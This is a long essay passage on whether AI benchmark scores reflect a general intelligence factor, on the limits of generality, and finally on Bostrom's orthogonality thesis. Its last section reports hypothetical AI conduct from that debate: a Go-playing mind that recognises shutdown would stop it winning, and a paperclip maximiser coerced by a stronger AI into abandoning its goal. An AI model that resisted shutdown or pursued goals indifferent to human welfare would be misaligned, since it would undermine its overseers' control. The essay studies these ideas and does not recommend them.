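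Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in 591 language models. They found a strong one but thought it reflected achievement more than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly measured something like crystallised intelligence and gave little evidence of fluid intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76 on the general factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used a much larger set of models and 19 short tasks, some of them unusual.

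Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind the index from around the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses fewer models but examines how the general factor changed over time.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
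|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor accounts for 66% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor accounts for 75% |
| Epoch AI, index data | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | First component accounts for about half |
| Epoch AI, correlations | At least 5 for each pair of tests | 15 or 17 (it gives both) | Median rank correlation of 0.73 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average rank correlation of 0.64 |
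| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component accounts for 90% |

(A rank correlation compares the order in which two tests place the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them.)

Most of these general factors account for more of the variance than the one in human tests, which typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent. Subject matter makes little difference to how strongly AI benchmarks correlate. In Epoch AI's data, the median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

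Taken at face value, these figures imply that a model's general score predicts its benchmark results much more closely than g predicts a person's test results. If one factor accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in a benchmark, models with the same general score would differ on it by about 7.5 points on a scale like that of IQ, compared with about 12 points on a typical test for people with the same g.

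### Why the figures are so high

If schoolchildren aged five to fifteen all took the same reading and arithmetic tests, their scores would correlate very strongly because older children do better on both. Reading scores would also correlate with shoe size, since older children have bigger feet. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but most analyses of AI models combine models from several years, and later models are better at almost everything. For instance, one set of results in Epoch AI's data runs from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher on almost any benchmark.

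Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He used five benchmarks, covering exam questions in many subjects, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. For each, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date, then analysed how far each model scored above or below the line. Release date accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in school arithmetic and 72 per cent in graduate-level science. After he removed its effect, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71.

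Release date explains some of the general factor but not most of it. Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size, which is the number of parameters, or values adjusted during training. Kearns controlled for size by predicting each task score from it and analysing what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share fell from about 62 to 49 per cent. A few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. Kearns thinks the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for size, and suspects the same of the factor found by Ilić and Gignac.

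Researchers should remove the effect of size if they want to know whether abilities go together among models of the same size. But size might be part of the reason abilities go together, since larger models trained on more text get better at a wide range of tasks. Controlling for size does not show whether a bigger model, like a bigger brain, has more of one general resource or more room for each of many separate skills.

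Krakauer gives two other reasons for caution. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text, which may give the models similar strengths. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and work to improve those scores. A well-funded company can work on all the benchmarks at once, so its models will do well on all of them, whether or not the skills are related. Human test-takers may practise too, but developers can redesign a model between tests.

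Some problems are statistical. Open models are often modified versions of one another, so a sample of thousands contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Many models have also been tested on only some of the benchmarks. For its component analysis, Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar models, which may make the scores look more consistent than they are.

The choice of tasks also matters. Haznitrama and colleagues needed only one factor for their ten mainstream benchmarks, but Kearns's data supported five, or six after controlling for model size. Two tasks that involved recalling details from lists correlated at 0.93, while a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars correlated at 0.11. A general factor appears in many sets of AI data, but its size depends heavily on which models and tasks researchers include.

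### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer also analysed the models from each period separately, using all the benchmarks except the science one. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven from the following six months, and 64 per cent among models released since September 2024. When he included the science benchmark, the share fell from 92 per cent in the first period to 77 per cent in the second.

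Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first mostly trained bigger models on more text, then began to specialise, for example by building models that reason at length before they answer. This is plausible, but the last period has only four models. Even if their scores were unrelated, the first component would on average account for well over half the variance, so the 64 per cent figure is weak evidence about these models. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not confirm a second factor with so few.

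The fall might also have occurred because the best models were by then getting nearly everything right on some of the benchmarks. Tests that are too easy weaken correlations among models, just as they do among able people. Harder benchmarks might show that models still differ in much the same general way.

Krakauer also reports signs that, apart from the general factor, abilities trade off against each other. After he removed the first component from the five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce almost the same average. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights, so removing the first component is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other. With five benchmarks, this makes the average remaining correlation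 about −0.25, whether or not improving a model's programming harms its mathematics.

The pattern of the remaining correlations is more informative than their average. School arithmetic still correlated positively with programming, and competition mathematics with graduate-level science. These pairs look like group factors, though 19 models are too few to be confident.

### Deep and contingent worlds

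Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI models. In what it calls a "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower this ability, so anything that improves a model at one task improves it at the others. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers must do different work to improve each one. Scores still correlate because customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay for the work on every ability.

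In the contingent world, abilities would correlate the way public services do in a country where rich towns have good roads, libraries and swimming pools. Resurfacing a road in one of those towns would do nothing for its library. Similarly, a company could make a model brilliant at law and hopeless at chemistry if it had any reason to. The deep world, which corresponds to the theory of a single capacity, would impose a tight causal constraint on how far abilities could diverge.

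Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary text and then outperformed specialised systems at many language tasks without being trained for each one.

Epoch AI found weak evidence for the contingent world in the second component of its data. The models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". These models did well at tasks that involved operating software over many steps, but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on this kind of coding work, and the benefits apparently did not extend far enough to make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the component was only just distinguishable from chance,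 and a deep world could still contain a few narrower abilities, as human minds do.

Developers also spend heavily on specialised training material, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries. They would have less reason to do this in a deep world, where they could train a model on the cheapest material and expect it to improve at everything. But this spending does not show how far the benefits spread, because practice with one industry's software might also help a model with another's.

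Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task they have never trained on, to see whether their scores correlate with the general factor. They should if the factor reflects a deep general ability. If it instead depends on which abilities developers chose to train, there is much less reason to expect a correlation. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, however, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for them. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make unexpected failures look more common than they are.

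An experiment would be more convincing. A developer could make three copies of one model, train one further in mathematics and another equally in law, and give the third no extra training. If the mathematics copy improved almost as much at law as the law copy did, that would be strong evidence for a deep world. If it improved only at mathematics, that would be evidence for a contingent one. The result could easily be in between, with large gains on related tasks and small ones elsewhere, as happens when people train their working memory. This question about general ability should be easier to answer for machines than for people, because psychologists cannot copy a person before teaching her something.

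Benchmarks may keep rising together in either world. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to how many tasks developers could train models on, given enough data and computing power. In a contingent world, though, developers would have to pay for every improvement, and skills that no customer wanted would lag.

### People and models on the same tests

People and AI models may each have a general factor without having the same one. Many ordinary people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do no better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. If we analyzed both groups together, scores on the two kinds of test could correlate negatively, as memory and puzzle scores did in the second zoo example.

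A statistical analysis from August 2026 compared recent AI models with nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. It scored them on four abilities instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, skill at long practical tasks, and performance on older question-and-answer tests. The best models were probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning. In fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average adult but were behind the experts.

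These four abilities are less certain than they sound. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and the analysis did not produce a single answer until the researchers added assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as skilled non-experts at everything, which builds a kind of general factor for people into the result. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

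Haznitrama and colleagues compared people and models more directly, by giving ten models and eleven people the same tests. In one test, a token is hidden in one of several boxes. Each time the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not held it before, so the player has to keep track of where it has been. People scored 0.90 out of 1 on average, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several still scored close to zero on a hard version that showed the boxes as a picture. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture.

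People mainly had trouble remembering, while many of the models mainly had trouble using information they already had in front of them. For eight of the ten models, the versions of the tests that were hard for people were not especially hard, and were sometimes easier. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern of difficulty similar to the human one. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better with pictures. But the results show that a test of working memory in people may measure something else in a machine, so a high score does not mean that the machine has that ability.

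Whether AI models show a general factor matters for attempts to define artificial general intelligence by human abilities. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that an AI system would qualify if it matched or exceeded the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their definition on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. The definition has the advantage of breadth, so a system could not qualify by excelling at only one thing.

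However, psychologists identified those abilities by studying how people differ. An ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree would not appear as a factor, however important it was, just as colour vision does not help explain who does well at coloured puzzles. A machine could therefore match an educated adult on every ability in the model and still be missing something that no intelligence test measures because nobody thought a person could lack it.

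Krakauer thinks that if AI is approaching general intelligence, a single component should come to account for performance across tasks. He takes the first component's falling share as a sign that AI is developing in another direction. This confuses g with generality. The pocket calculators had a very large general factor but could only do arithmetic, and a set of models that all did every task perfectly would have no general factor.

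## Whether any mind could be good at every task

A mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem limits the range of tasks that any mind could do, though much less than its name suggests.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known version in 1997. They proved that every method of searching for the best solution does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, as long as it never checks the same place twice. A similar result holds for learning. An example with three yes-or-no questions shows why.

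A forager finds red, brown and white mushrooms, and each kind is either edible or poisonous. That makes eight possible worlds (2 × 2 × 2). She learns the truth about red and brown, and has to guess about white. Suppose she assumes that white is like brown:

| Red | Brown | Her guess for white | If white is edible | If white is poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edible | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong |
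| Edible | Poisonous | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |
| Poisonous | Edible | Edible | Right | Wrong |
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Poisonous | Wrong | Right |

She is right in four of the eight worlds. If she assumed that white was the opposite of brown, she would be right in the other four. A cleverer rule would not help, because the two worlds in each row look identical to her when she guesses. She has to make the same guess in both, so she is right in exactly one. Tossing a coin would also make her right half the time.

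Trying more mushrooms would not help either. If she had tried 99 kinds, her guess about the hundredth would still be right in half of the possible worlds, because the first 99 would give her no information about it.

### Why real tasks are different

The theorem gives every possible world equal weight, which nobody has reason to do. Suppose the three mushrooms are closely related, so they are usually alike. Each of the two worlds in which all three are alike has a probability of 35 per cent, and each of the other six has a probability of 5 per cent. A forager who assumes that white is like brown will now be right 80 per cent of the time, and one who assumes the opposite only 20 per cent.

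Almost all possible worlds have no pattern to learn. A hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, and nearly all of those sets look like a record of coin tosses. Real tasks come from a much more orderly world, where bread that was safe yesterday is usually safe today. A mind could therefore be excellent at every task anyone will ever set it and still do no better than chance when averaged over all possible tasks.

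Stuart Armstrong, who studies the risks of AI, made a similar point in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014). He found the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because we only need a mind to do well in most environments. This is right if "most" means most of the environments the mind is likely to meet, but no mind can do well in most of the possible environments.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the theorem more seriously and conclude from it that a truly general AI is not feasible. They also argue that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at those.

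The argument about energy is separate, since unlimited energy would not help the forager. It also assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. Someone who has learned arithmetic can use it for accounts, cooking and navigation without relearning it for each. How much a generalist loses to a specialist therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, and the theorem does not establish how much that is.

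### Tasks that need opposite actions

Some tasks are impossible for everyone, so it may be fairer to ask whether one mind could do every task that some mind can do. The medieval philosopher Ramon Llull tried to devise a general art that would solve all solvable problems. In *General Intelligence* (2017), the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo restates this ambition in terms of policies, or rules for choosing actions. A task is solvable if some policy gets an acceptable result with finite resources, and the question is whether a single policy could get acceptable results on every solvable task.

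If anything can count as a task, no mind could be good at every task. A traveller reaches a fork in the road at night, with no map or signpost. In one world the left road leads to a village and the right road over a cliff, and in another world the reverse is true. Each task is solvable, because always going left works in the first world and always going right works in the second. But no traveller can be reliable at both, however intelligent she is.

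If she could turn back after a few steps, she could learn which world she was in. The limit applies only when a mind has to act before it can find out what task it faces, and cannot undo its mistakes. Under those conditions it constrains every mind, but it comes from missing information and would not stop a mind from being good at both mathematics and music.

### Universal intelligence

If the possible tasks should not count equally, a measure of generality needs some other way to weight them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

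Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that gives the agent information and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, with total rewards limited to between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment, which measures the environment's complexity. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

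The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Among worlds with a hundred kinds of mushroom, one where all are edible would count far more than one where it takes a long list to specify which are edible. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to such a weighted average, so some agents can be better than others overall.

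Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues also object that no finite system could have strong ability in all computable environments. But the formula gives every agent a score, whether high or low. Very complex environments have so little weight that failing in nearly all of them would barely lower an agent's score.

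A more serious objection is that K depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a one-word command for the rules of chess, chess would be a very simple environment. Suppose chess and bridge were the only two environments, and one language described chess in three bits and bridge in five, while another did the reverse. An agent that earned 0.8 at chess and nothing at bridge would outrank an all-rounder in the first language and fall far behind in the second:

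| Agent | Reward at chess | Reward at bridge | Score if chess is simpler | Score if bridge is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0.8 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| All-rounder | 0.4 | 1 | 0.081 | 0.138 |

Changing the language can change K by only a limited number of bits, however complex the environment, but a difference of just 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that any agent a computer can run, however foolish, would score close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. We could require a simple machine with no special commands, but we would then need a way to decide which machines are simple.

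### Separating generality from capability

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, starts from the difficulty of tasks and measures an agent's generality without comparing it with other agents. An agent that scores 1 on four tasks and 0 on a fifth has the same average, 0.8, as one that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on all five. The second seems more general, but uneven scores don't always mean that an agent is narrow. We would expect any beginner at chess, for example, to score unevenly by solving the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

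He therefore plots the share of tasks an agent can do, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. The area under this curve is the agent's capability, Ψ. Its generality depends on how closely the curve resembles a step, with success at everything up to some difficulty and failure at everything beyond:

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / S

Three imaginary locksmiths show how it works. They try to open many locks, with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 10:

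| Locksmith | Locks opened | Capability | Spread | Rescaled generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | All up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Carla | None up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The last column puts generality on a scale from −1 to 1 because Anna's spread is zero, and dividing by it would make her generality infinite. All three locksmiths are equally capable, but Anna is the most general. Perhaps Ben never learned to open one make of lock, which accounts for half the locks at every difficulty. As long as difficulty is based on the locks themselves, such as how many pins they have, each locksmith's result doesn't depend on the other two.

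By this measure, an agent can be both capable and general. If Anna learned to open every lock up to difficulty 9, her capability would rise to 9 and her generality would stay at the maximum. The measure also suggests an answer to the argument about limited energy. If harder tasks take more resources to master, and all tasks are equally common and rewarding, an agent gets the most from its resources by mastering the easy tasks of every kind first. But a specialist could still do better if one hard task is far more rewarding than the rest, as it might be for a bird that lives on a single kind of well-hidden food.

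Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend in *On the Measure of a Model* that researchers evaluate language models for generality, which doesn't require assuming that a hidden property called intelligence produces the scores. They credit their formula for spread to Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues, but the two formulas are not equivalent. The one in the 2025 paper measures how far the difficulties of the tasks an agent succeeds at lie from the average difficulty of those tasks. By that formula, Carla would be exactly as general as Anna, and Anna would become less general if she learned to open harder locks. The case for measuring generality doesn't depend on this formula, but a developer who used it could penalise a model for improving.

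### Results for people, animals and machines

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues applied his measure to the results of 496 people who tried 23 mazes. Their rescaled generality averaged 0.31, and about 13 per cent of them failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. No single factor accounted for more than about 12 per cent of the variance in the results, yet some individuals were very general.

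Another test was to complete series of letters. The 48 people who took it averaged 0.45 for generality. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet also did very well, but were less general than most of the people because they solved some difficult series with such steps and missed easier ones with other patterns.

The results for animals varied. Ten rats had to tell a new smell from up to 71 earlier ones. Their accuracy declined only slightly as the number of smells grew, whereas with a fixed memory capacity they should have done well up to some number and then failed. Their generality was therefore low. In a test of recognising distorted pictures, people were more general than macaques and six artificial neural networks. People and macaques always scored above 60 per cent on the easiest pictures, where guessing would give 50 per cent, but none of the networks did.

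The researchers concluded that people tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, although programs did better on one set of simple tasks with rewards. More capable agents were not usually less general. In the mazes, for instance, the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03.

These measurements mostly cover generality within one kind of task. Someone who solves every maze up to a certain difficulty may be bad at languages. Most of the programs were much narrower than today's language models, and the results depend on how researchers measure difficulty. Among 419 programs that classified irises by the size of their petals and sepals, the more capable ones were less general by one measure of difficulty, but not by another.

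### One general method or many narrow ones

A mind might be good at many tasks because it has one method that works for all of them, or because it has many methods and a way to choose between them. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, an exploratory online essay, calls these the compact and ensemble hypotheses. If general intelligence is compact, getting better at predicting the weather should help a mind predict share prices, whereas if it is an ensemble, the mind has to learn each subject largely from scratch. Epoch AI draws a similar distinction between deep and contingent worlds.

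The essay tentatively cites human face perception as evidence against the compact hypothesis. At six months, babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The argument is that a fully general method for recognising faces would not narrow like this.

But a general method of learning could produce this result in a baby who sees only human faces. The essay also describes people born blind, whose visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille. This suggests at least part of the brain can learn more than one kind of task. A mind could therefore have one general way of learning and still end up with many narrow skills. For example, Google DeepMind's MuZero used the same learning method to master Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, but its developers trained a separate network for each game.

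Armstrong thinks that general intelligence is possible but may be harder to build than a powerful specialist. In his example, a mind has social, spatial and scientific ability, each scored out of 100, and its power is the three scores multiplied together. Suppose that minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) take equal effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the specialist is the most powerful, even though a very low score in any ability greatly reduces the product.

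Combining specialists might not solve the problem. Armstrong supposes that a social specialist and a spatial one reach only (21, 21, 5) together, because they work together badly. Their combined power is then 2,205, less than either had alone. If they could combine without loss, it would be 50,000. He chose these numbers to show what is possible, and they are not evidence about what different abilities require.

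### Whether human intelligence is general

Armstrong also thinks that humans are far from general intelligences, because we would probably be hopeless at predicting what a randomly chosen complicated computer program would do. Wei Dai replied in the comments that nothing with limited computing power could predict random programs. He pointed instead to the hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, in which people have learned to specialise even though evolution never produced specialists in them.

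The writer Kevin Kelly has a different reason for doubt. In an essay that The New Atlantis quotes at length, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in a single order. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless and that neither humans nor AIs will have general-purpose minds. Neither conclusion follows from intelligence having many dimensions. A mind could be good on all of them, and if it were better than a human on all of them, it would be smarter in a clear sense.

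The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public quarrel over this question between two prominent AI researchers in December 2025. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is an illusion. He argued, for example, that people are bad at chess because they lack the memory to search enough moves.

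Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he called brains "extremely general", because they are approximately Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. He argued that such a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

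Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors answer Hassabis in their paper. They deny confusing the two terms, since they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, people with finite time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems good at chess only because other humans are so bad at it. LeCun said in February 2026 that we think we are general because we can only imagine problems we can understand, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*.

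Neither side's standard helps much in distinguishing general minds from narrow ones. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory would be a Turing machine in the same sense, but most people would not call a laptop that runs only a chess program a general intelligence. The other standard is too strict, because every finite mind can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule that gives an arbitrary yes or no to every combination of just 20 yes-or-no features is a list of more than a million answers. If failing to learn most such lists makes humans specialised, then every finite mind is specialised.

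### Disagreements about facts and about a word

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Hassabis is about what "general" means. Both accept that finite systems must specialise and that people play chess worse than computers do. Hassabis calls a mind general if it could learn anything in principle, while LeCun reserves the word for something that no human can do. Goldfeder and colleagues think the word matters because researchers who regard humans as general may aim only to imitate them. They would rather aim for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and also do useful things humans cannot. That goal is reasonable, but someone who calls humans general could adopt it too.

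How far human learning reaches is a disputed factual question. Goldfeder and colleagues think that people adapt very well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Chemical engineering, Wei Dai's example, is hard to fit into that range unless the range includes any skill that can be built from older ones, such as planning and handling objects. To test the claim, researchers would have to say in advance which tasks lie outside the range and then see how well people learn them. Otherwise, any success could be counted as something evolution prepared us for.

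How much generality reduces skill at a single task is also a factual question. Researchers could train one system only on chess and another on chess and 99 other tasks, with the same total computing power, and compare how well they play. If the second played almost as well, generality would reduce skill at chess only slightly for that set of tasks. If it played much worse, the researchers could increase its computing power until it caught up, and so measure how much extra computing power the other 99 tasks required.

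## Whether intelligence limits what a mind wants

A mind that could do every task would still need a reason to choose one over another. General intelligence might limit those reasons as well as the mind's abilities. Perhaps intelligent people tend to be kind, or no highly intelligent mind could devote itself to something pointless.

We can't learn from g alone whether intelligence limits what a mind wants, because psychologists calculate g only from tests of ability. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, explains that an intelligence test measures maximal performance, the best people can do when they try hard under strict conditions. A personality questionnaire measures typical behaviour, which is what people usually do under little outside pressure.

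Two chemists could get identical marks on every test in a battery even if one develops vaccines and the other makes poisons. To learn whether g is related to people's goals, researchers have to measure those goals separately and see whether they correlate with g.

### Ability and personality in humans

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike claimed that intelligence goes with virtue and goodwill, and with health, sanity and sensitivity to beauty. Ackerman notes that Thorndike gave no data. In 1940, Irving Lorge collected about 200 correlations between intelligence and personality, and their median was 0.04.

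The largest meta-analysis covers 79 personality traits and 97 abilities, using research done between 1925 and 2013. The researchers published its data as the *Personality Traits and Cognitive Abilities Relations Database*. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports how each trait correlates with general mental ability, after correcting for measurement error. The last column below comes from *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, which leaves out a very large survey of American high-school students.

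| Trait | People | Correlation with general mental ability | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas | 27,990 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Industriousness | 383,960 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Openness | 280,446 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Compassion | 357,568 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 345,165 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Machiavellianism (readiness to manipulate people) | 3,247 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cooperation | 9,513 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
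| Agreeableness | 329,621 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Extraversion | 393,929 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Neuroticism | 403,087 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Uneven temper | 396,668 | −0.29 | −0.08 |

The correlation for compassion, which seems to support Thorndike, depends on Project Talent. That survey supplied all but 3,021 of the people in the sample, and without its participants the correlation disappears. It may have found something real about those students, but it may also have measured compassion in an unusual way. Stanek and Ones argue in *Of Anchors & Sails* that the links between personality and ability go well beyond openness. That is probably true, though several of their larger correlations depend heavily on this survey.

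Of the traits Stanek and Ones studied, interest in ideas correlates most strongly with ability, and it may affect ability more than ability affects it. Cattell suggested that someone who prefers books to company will end up with a bigger vocabulary. If so, openness should correlate more strongly with knowledge than with reasoning, and Ackerman reports that studies of similar traits support this. Stanek and Ones's figures are less consistent, since openness correlates at only 0.09 with fluid ability overall but at 0.31 with one kind of fluid reasoning.

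Psychologists often call a correlation of 0.30 large, which is reasonable for an influence that adds up over many people or many years. But a correlation of that size predicts only loosely what one person will be like. Even if g correlated at 0.40 with interest in ideas, a woman whose g is two standard deviations above average would have about a one in five chance of being less interested in ideas than the average person. Her chance of being less agreeable than average is about a half, the same as anyone else's.

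Two traits can be related even when their correlation is near zero. Ackerman points out that both extremes of a trait like agreeableness can cause problems, since some people quarrel with everyone and others never stand up for themselves. If the most able people tended to be in the middle, ability and agreeableness would be related, but their correlation could still be near zero because an ordinary correlation measures only straight-line relationships.

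Personality traits also differ from goals. A burglar who plans carefully and arrives on time is conscientious. In the human data, ability only weakly predicts how cooperative or manipulative someone is, but the data measure what people ultimately want only indirectly.

### The orthogonality thesis

Even perfect data on humans would cover only one kind of mind. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem far apart to us, but their brains were nearly identical relative to the range of possible minds.

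Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns this wider range. He claims that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning something a mind wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. An artificial mind could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular island. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so a mind's position on one axis would not fix its position on the other. If he is right, there is no universal constraint linking intelligence to goals. His argument goes roughly as follows:

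1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
2. A mind can use this skill to pursue any final goal.
3. Having more of this skill does not force a mind to adopt a particular final goal.
4. So nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal.

The first premise defines intelligence as skill at getting results. Bostrom chose this definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and for that, skill matters more than whether the results are sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain on Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his appointments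 around it.

Satellite navigation shows why the second premise is plausible. Better maps and faster software will find a quicker route whether the driver is going to a hospital or to a bank he intends to rob. In *Arguing orthogonality published form*, Armstrong supports the premise with AIXI, a theoretical agent that is far too demanding to build but could have almost any goal. He also argues that physically possible agents could be superintelligent and have almost any goal, and that if humans can build human-level AI, they could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals.

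The third premise is the most disputed. David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. On that view, learning more facts could never by itself change a mind's final goals. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. A mind might have some other desire strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produced, or it might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. It might even be so alien that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

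Bostrom says "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. In the strong version, nearly any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, while in the weak version, each pairing is possible in some environment. The paper's counterexamples apply only to the strong version.

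### Whether better reasoning leads to better values

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the thesis holds only for this narrow, instrumental kind of intelligence. People who warn about superintelligent AI usually mean a mind that surpasses humans at nearly everything, which ought to include moral reasoning. Müller and Cannon imagine such a mind whose goal is to win at Go. It can work out that it will not win if someone turns it off. They ask why it could not also realise that it should consider whether winning at Go is worth so much.

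The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that a machine could reflect on its goals, but would need some standard for judging them. He imagines a machine that wants only to make paperclips and is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. Since it cares only about paperclips so far, it asks which goal would lead to more of them, and the answer is nearly always its present goal.

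The same reasoning allows exceptions. In another of his examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find, but offers to build and look after a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. The machine agrees because this is the best way to get paperclips, so its goal changes completely without any moral improvement.

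This reply relies on the difference between understanding a moral rule and caring about it. An anthropologist can learn what a religion forbids without adopting its rules. Similarly, a machine could correctly conclude that killing people would break the Ten Commandments and still see no reason not to kill them.

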